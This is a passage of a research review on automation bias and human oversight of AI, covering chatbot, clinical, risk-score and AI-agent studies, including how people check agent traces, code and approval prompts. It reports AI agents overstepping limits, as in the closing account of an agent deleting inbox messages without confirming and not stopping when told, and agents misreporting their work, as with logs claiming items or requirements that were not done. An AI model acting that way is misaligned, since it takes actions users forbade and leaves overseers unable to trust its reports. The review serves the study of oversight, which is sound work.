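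People who could consult a chatbot did so on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Time pressure did not remove the pattern, and neither did payment combined with feedback on each answer.

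Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. People who trusted AI more and people who enjoyed effortful thinking less were the most likely to surrender. Shaw and Nave propose that AI now acts as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. But the students in Skitka's flight simulation also did better with an aid where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so the results don't require a new theory. If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stay the same, the chatbot improves average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time, so the results also don't show that people would be better off without it.

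### Where the wrong answers came from

None of these experiments used errors at the rate or of the kind that people now meet in ordinary use.

| Study | Model | Source of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o | The models' own errors, on questions spread across levels of confidence (50% to 63% right) |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, with sources from Perplexity | Researchers asked for support for the wrong answer |
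| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DCNet | The models' own errors, four in every ten by selection |
| Cohen and colleagues, law school questions | GPT-5 | The model's own errors, four in every ten by selection |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Step 3.5 Flash | Questions the model almost always got wrong |
| Shaw and Nave | A chatbot with hidden instructions | Researchers instructed it to be wrong |

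Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the other five. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often chatbots mislead people today, but better evidence of what people do when they see a wrong answer.

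### Uncertainty, sources and contradictions

A simple remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. In their second round, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose and fell with these phrases. The researchers then simulated matched wording by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase fit the model's confidence. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong.

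Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, however. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment had the same result with confidence figures. Honest wording about uncertainty would be more useful to an officer who can respond to "I am not sure" by phoning the applicant's employer.

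An AI's probabilities can also be used to choose between its answer and a person's. Cohen and colleagues tried this on the existing answers from the puzzle group that saw probabilities. Their rule was to use the AI's answer if its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and the student's answer otherwise. This would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students and 60% for the AI. Because the researchers worked this out afterwards, the rule needs a test with new people. It would also work badly with a model that is confident when it is wrong, as GPT-5 often was on the law school questions.

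In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. The last column is the average of the results for right and wrong AI answers.

| What people saw with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
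| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw sources agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. When an explanation accompanied the sources, people agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither. A product that shows both, as many now do, may lose much of the benefit of the sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click on any of the links, while 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, which would be dangerous if the sources were bad. The experiment's sources were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and chatbots invented them.

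People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The explanation for the question about Brazil, for instance, stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could have divided one number by the other and found that the share is roughly half. The researchers did not insert the contradictions, so these three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

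Kim and colleagues recommend that interfaces highlight such contradictions. They also cite research in which language models often changed their answer when asked the same question again. A bank could run each application several times and show the officer where the answers differ before she reads a persuasive paragraph for any of them. The experiments here did not test this, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass the check. When the answers do differ, the officer would at least know that the model can produce an argument for either decision.

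## Do the findings hold for professionals at work?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd-workers or students who judged unfamiliar cases for a small payment. A radiologist or a judge knows the work, may have other evidence and has to answer for a bad decision. Regulators rely on this difference. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before it takes effect. If clinicians miss errors as often as crowd-workers do, that review offers patients little protection.

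### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Physicians accepted wrong computer advice long before modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI but were chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the published results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

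| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced group did as well as the supposed AI. All three groups accepted about four-fifths of the right suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists may have accepted as many as four-fifths of the wrong ones too, which would mean they could hardly tell the two apart. The very experienced radiologists accepted at most 55% of the wrong ones. Experience therefore seems to have helped radiologists recognize wrong suggestions without making them more suspicious of suggestions in general.

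These figures exaggerate the danger in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical studies, points out that the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The figures also compare only right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion, which was probably in between.

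A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found an even larger difference by experience. Nine readers looked at scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that the AI had no effect on experts, but both studies suggest that expertise helps.

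People may also be responding to advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. According to Sánchez, wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave clinicians much more information than the radiologists, who had only an image to judge. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia,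 heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

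| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have had no effect or prevented more than half of the harm. A highlighted bone warns only someone who realises that the model should have used the lungs, and the heatmap doesn't show that. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

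Without heatmaps, the loss in accuracy from a biased prediction was about four times the gain from an ordinary one. At those rates, the AI would improve average accuracy only if fewer than about one case in five involved the bias. A hospital would still have to consider which patients the bias affected, since a bias against people over 80 harms the same group every time.

### When an AI gets worse

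Clinicians may use a system that works well for months and then fails, perhaps after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used for. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in their first years of practice and 11 more experienced doctors.

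The participants learned that an AI for recognising abnormal heart sounds had been 96% accurate in tests. They then classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, replaying each as often as they liked. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. In the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying each recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

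Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than they had done without it. In the group that answered alone before getting the AI's advice, accuracy on those first answers stayed roughly level, so people's hearing hadn't got worse.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block it seems to have hurt. People who answered first were right on 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues had a similar result. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The evidence on order is therefore mixed, even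 among clinicians.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. The early decline was easy to miss, but by the last ten recordings most people should have suspected something. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of recordings alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with it on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten and 8 of the last ten.

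They seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered alone first, confidence in those first answers declined even though their accuracy did not, and it declined sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy gave the AI authority. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, offers some support. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing an AI's output, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

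The experiment can't separate the effect of the failing AI from that of the mismatched pictures in the last block, and few real systems decline to zero within 40 cases. Only one participant in six had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. Experience made no difference to the results, but a sample with 11 experienced physicians could easily miss a difference.

### Results from real patients

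Experiments that include many AI errors are useful for studying how clinicians handle them, but they can't show whether patients do better or worse overall. Trials in real clinics can show this, and some have had favourable results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

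The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, many of which an earlier reading might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so AI support increased detections without increasing missed cancers. It is unknown whether fewer women die as a result.

This result seems to conflict with an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found 71% when reading without the marks and 39% when reading with them. Both results can be true, because a real system may miss so few cancers that its help with the others outweighs the harm from those it misses.

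AI has been less helpful when it offers a whole diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. The median score was 76% for those using GPT-4 and 74% for those using ordinary reference tools, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on an image is quick to inspect, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This fits the argument about the effort of checking, although the trial didn't test it, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

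Training might help physicians use such advice better, but there is little evidence yet. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Some were given advice with serious errors in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the rest. Training therefore did not remove the problem, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced it, because every physician had taken the course.

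### Does skill fade when an AI helps?

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use. The first direct test of this in medicine came from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial, an AI that marked suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how colonoscopy doctors performed when the AI was off.

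A study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that all the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the detection rate fell for most of them.

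Calling this "deskilling" goes beyond the evidence. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns that factors other than AI may have influenced the result. Three months is also a short time to forget skills learned over 2,000 procedures. A habit of waiting for the marks to appear would better explain such a quick fall, and would be easier to reverse.

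A longer study by Okumura and colleagues in Japan found no decline in doctors' skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that it followed doctors for three years and matched more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further, including when they worked without AI, while the weaker ones neither improved nor declined. But the study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

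*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study, points out that in the same data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in procedures without AI as in those with it. They also found more of the larger adenomas without AI. The letter proposes that the AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

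That is possible, but doctors may have chosen to use the AI on patients who differed from the others in ways that matching did not remove. The randomised trial, which partly checks for this, found adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres in 10.6% of patients with AI and 5.8% without, while the letter reports fewer with AI in the Japanese data. For that size at least, the randomised result deserves more weight. Neither result shows whether AI makes doctors miss cancers.

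### Child welfare and the courts

Some professionals have overridden a faulty system's recommendations at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs because of a technical fault, and the workers saw wrong scores without knowing it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

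Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the score alone, the rates of investigation for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. The workers' decisions cut this gap to 9%. The workers said they considered the whole situation, including what the score left out, such as the allegation the caller had just made. A high score based on a family's old records is weak evidence of how serious today's complaint is.

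A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better for each child, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear. But the workers did not have to understand the model to correct it, because they had a relevant fact that the model lacked.

Judges have such facts too, but their overrides look much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. When judges overrode the risk score, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events.

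Judges can also stop paying attention to a risk score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky after a law required judges to consider one. The share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits, so over-reliance was not the main problem there.

### Evidence, feedback, time and blame

| Setting | Evidence besides the AI's output | Feedback on the right answer | Result |
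|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | The recording and its picture | None during the task | Did worse than without a failing AI |
| Respiratory failure | Symptoms, examination, laboratory results, X-ray | Not reported | Did worse with a biased model |
| Child welfare | The caller's allegation, county records | Partial and late | Followed wrong scores less often |
| Bail | The hearing and details of the case | Only for released defendants | Most judges' overrides did worse than the score |

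People probably need independent evidence to correct an AI, but the table shows that it isn't enough. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had plenty of it and still followed the biased model. One difference is that the hotline workers used the same tool for years and could learn what it left out, whereas the clinicians used their model for a few cases. The bail judges also had time to learn, so experience with a tool doesn't guarantee that people will correct it either.

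Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. This limits how much feedback can help them. Individual doctors also can't see some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. According to Sánchez, the test showed that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out these error rates. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor systems across many patients.

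Time pressure probably makes matters worse, as an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' trial argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in the heart-sound experiment could listen as often as they wanted.

The experimental evidence on accountability comes mostly from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier experiment, holding professional pilots accountable in a similar way made no clear difference, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable was the cause.

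At work, blame can also push people towards following the AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if she rejects a right one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. A judge's incentives are less balanced, because newspapers may report a crime committed by someone she released, but nobody can identify a defendant she detained who would have done no harm.

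### Judging decisions without knowing the right answer

This missing information is the main difficulty with field studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided part of it because the technical fault gave them both a wrong score and a corrected one for the same child. They could show that workers resisted the fault, but the corrected score is still a prediction, so they could not tell from it whether a particular child was in danger.

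Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can learn about some of the defendants a strict judge would have detained by looking at similar defendants released by a more lenient judge. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of them miss their trial. A more lenient judge with 100 similar cases releases 80, and 11 miss it. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus ten more, then 4 of those ten missed their trial. Defendants like those ten, whom the strict judge would detain, therefore have a 40% risk of missing trial, compared with 10% for those she releases. The method depends on the two judges ranking defendants in roughly the same way, and it provides no direct information about the 20 whom both would detain.

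A randomised trial such as MASAI can compare what later happens to patients in the groups with and without the AI, so researchers don't need to know the right answer for every patient at the time of the decision. The comparison shows whether adding the AI helped on average, but not which recommendations the radiologists should have rejected. A bank could run a similar trial by randomly assigning applications to officers with and without the software, but it would have to lend to some of the people it normally turns down to find out whether the refusals were right.

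## Can people judge the actions of AI agents?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look at the scan again. An AI agent's work is harder to judge because its latest step may look fine even when it made a mistake several steps earlier. Suppose the loan officer asks an agent to write to every applicant the bank rejected this week. The agent filters the case list, finds the addresses and drafts the letters. It then displays an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny its next action, which reads "Send 40 letters?" The letters are polite and correctly addressed, but the agent set the filter wrongly at the start, so twelve of them would tell people with open applications that the bank has rejected them. The prompt doesn't show this error, and the officer can't take the letters back once she clicks "allow".

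Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and mistakes are independent, it will complete a 30-step task without a mistake only about 55% of the time. The officer could find the mistake by examining every step, but she gave the task to the agent so that she wouldn't have to do that work.

### Where a person can step in

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that use a browser, run code and handle files, which gives its user several chances to intervene. The agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser live and take over at any point. The agent must get approval before any action it can't undo. When it finishes, the user sees the answer, a summary and the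 full trace, which records each action in words and includes regular screenshots.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 professional developers experienced with coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

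The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning during a task, and the others only skimmed it. One developer found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't fix the problem, and that it was better to stop it and start again with a new prompt. Small tasks also finish quickly, so there is little to watch. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may behave differently.

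The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work, and they used shortcuts to do it. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it looked right. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which is fair given the amount of code. But a sensible plan doesn't show whether the agent carried it out properly, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

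Live monitoring may be more useful when a web page is designed to push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Tang and colleagues studied agents on these manipulative pages in *Dark patterns meet GUI agents* (2026). According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the study found that overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but also took mental effort and caused attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one thing and misses others.

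### What people miss in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conducted three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI and could intervene whenever they liked.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
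| List every appetiser with tuna on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted the result anyway.

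Some participants accepted imperfect results on purpose. One noticed the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but decided five was enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing part of the result. Accepting an agent's work is therefore harder to score as right or wrong than accepting a diagnosis.

Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (for example, that the family didn't live in Washington State). People judged 39% of the wrong results correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. But each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain the differences.

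When people accepted a wrong result, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they would have done the same. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible series of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one correctly.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four of which were wrong. They used the ordinary trace for half of the results and the new display for the other half. The effect sizes in the table are Hedges' *g*.

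| | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain, and even the increase in speed could be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

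The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but followed the agent's own record, so it showed a green tick even when the record wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said that he could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

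Another approach is to take people directly to the evidence. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run contained anything needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to select the pages needed for checking and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the evidence highlighted. In one run, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

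Fourteen people tested HANSEL on eight tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in four of them. They used HANSEL for half the tasks, and for the other half they had the agent's answer with links to its sources. They could see the trace in both cases. They had to submit the right answer, which meant correcting the agent's mistakes as well as noticing them.

Right answers took people an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. People also reported less effort with HANSEL. They submitted right answers in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. These results are much stronger evidence that HANSEL makes checking faster than that it makes checking more accurate. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that human reviewers considered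 evidence, and it can't select a page that the agent never opened.

### Checks that could not reveal the mistake

People can check an agent's work carefully and still miss a mistake if they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks, wrong in two where it failed the automatic checks that came with the task, and wrong in the remaining two where it passed them, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

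One task was to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, and a test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers recorded how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

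| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Very few people accepted the code without checking it further. The most failures occurred at the next stage, because many participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code. Five participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

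Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed one. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Skill in Python seemed to help, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference.

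A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after code that had failed the automatic checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. This comparison is fragile because the 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants fixed silent defects about as often before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

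Feedback is a more plausible explanation for the improvement during the session. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't make extra checks more often, but they were better at recognising defects. Practice may also have helped, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Developers at work get no warning that three tasks in a row may contain hidden defects.

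### What should an approval prompt show?

Reviewing a payment or an email after it has gone out is too late to stop it, so many agents ask for approval first. Hossain and colleagues studied what the approval request should contain. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Later, the agent asks to send a file called report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks harmless. But a person who sees only the request can't know that the agent built the file from the individual invoice rows, which the user said it must not send.

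The researchers tested four interfaces, each with 20 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media:

- a plain prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt with the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- a full log, which added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order of time
- a consequence view, which contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around the effect of the action.

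In the invoice example, the consequence view quoted the user's restriction at the top and highlighted the steps where the agent selected the rows and created the file. It also displayed a statement above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction. Each person judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

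| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

When people were shown more information, they approved fewer safe and unsafe requests, but approvals of unsafe actions fell much further. The figures give a d′ of about 1.3 for the plain prompt, 1.6 for the full log and 1.8 for the consequence view. The log and the consequence view therefore seem to have helped people tell unsafe actions from safe ones. By contrast, the used-car display in Mishra and colleagues' experiment mostly made people accept more of everything.

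Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the extra benefit of organising them is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios, people approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often with the consequence view than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The consequence view had no advantage when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such actions with each display. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

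In ordinary use, unsafe requests would be much rarer than one in two. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would approve five or six of the ten with the plain prompt and two or three with the consequence view. But the consequence view would also lead them to refuse about 140 safe requests, compared with 83 with the plain prompt, and spend nearly five more hours deciding. It may be worthwhile for payments, but probably not for renaming files.

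The consequence view also needs a reliable source for its statements. Hossain and colleagues' system uses a separate program, the monitor, instead of the agent's own description of its work. The monitor records each action and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations. When the system blocked every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With incomplete records, however, the same policy cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 77%. These results suggest that software should block the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people, as the researchers recommend.

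Participants in the experiment never saw a wrong consequence statement. If the monitor misses a violation, the statement could reassure the reviewer, as the green ticks may have done in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong statements.

### Habituation and rules set in advance

People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people automatically accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar, and in which few people read or understood Android permission screens. Agents make habituation likely because they can produce many prompts and most of their actions are harmless.

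Setting rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts, but the software has to enforce them, because instructing the agent may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to.

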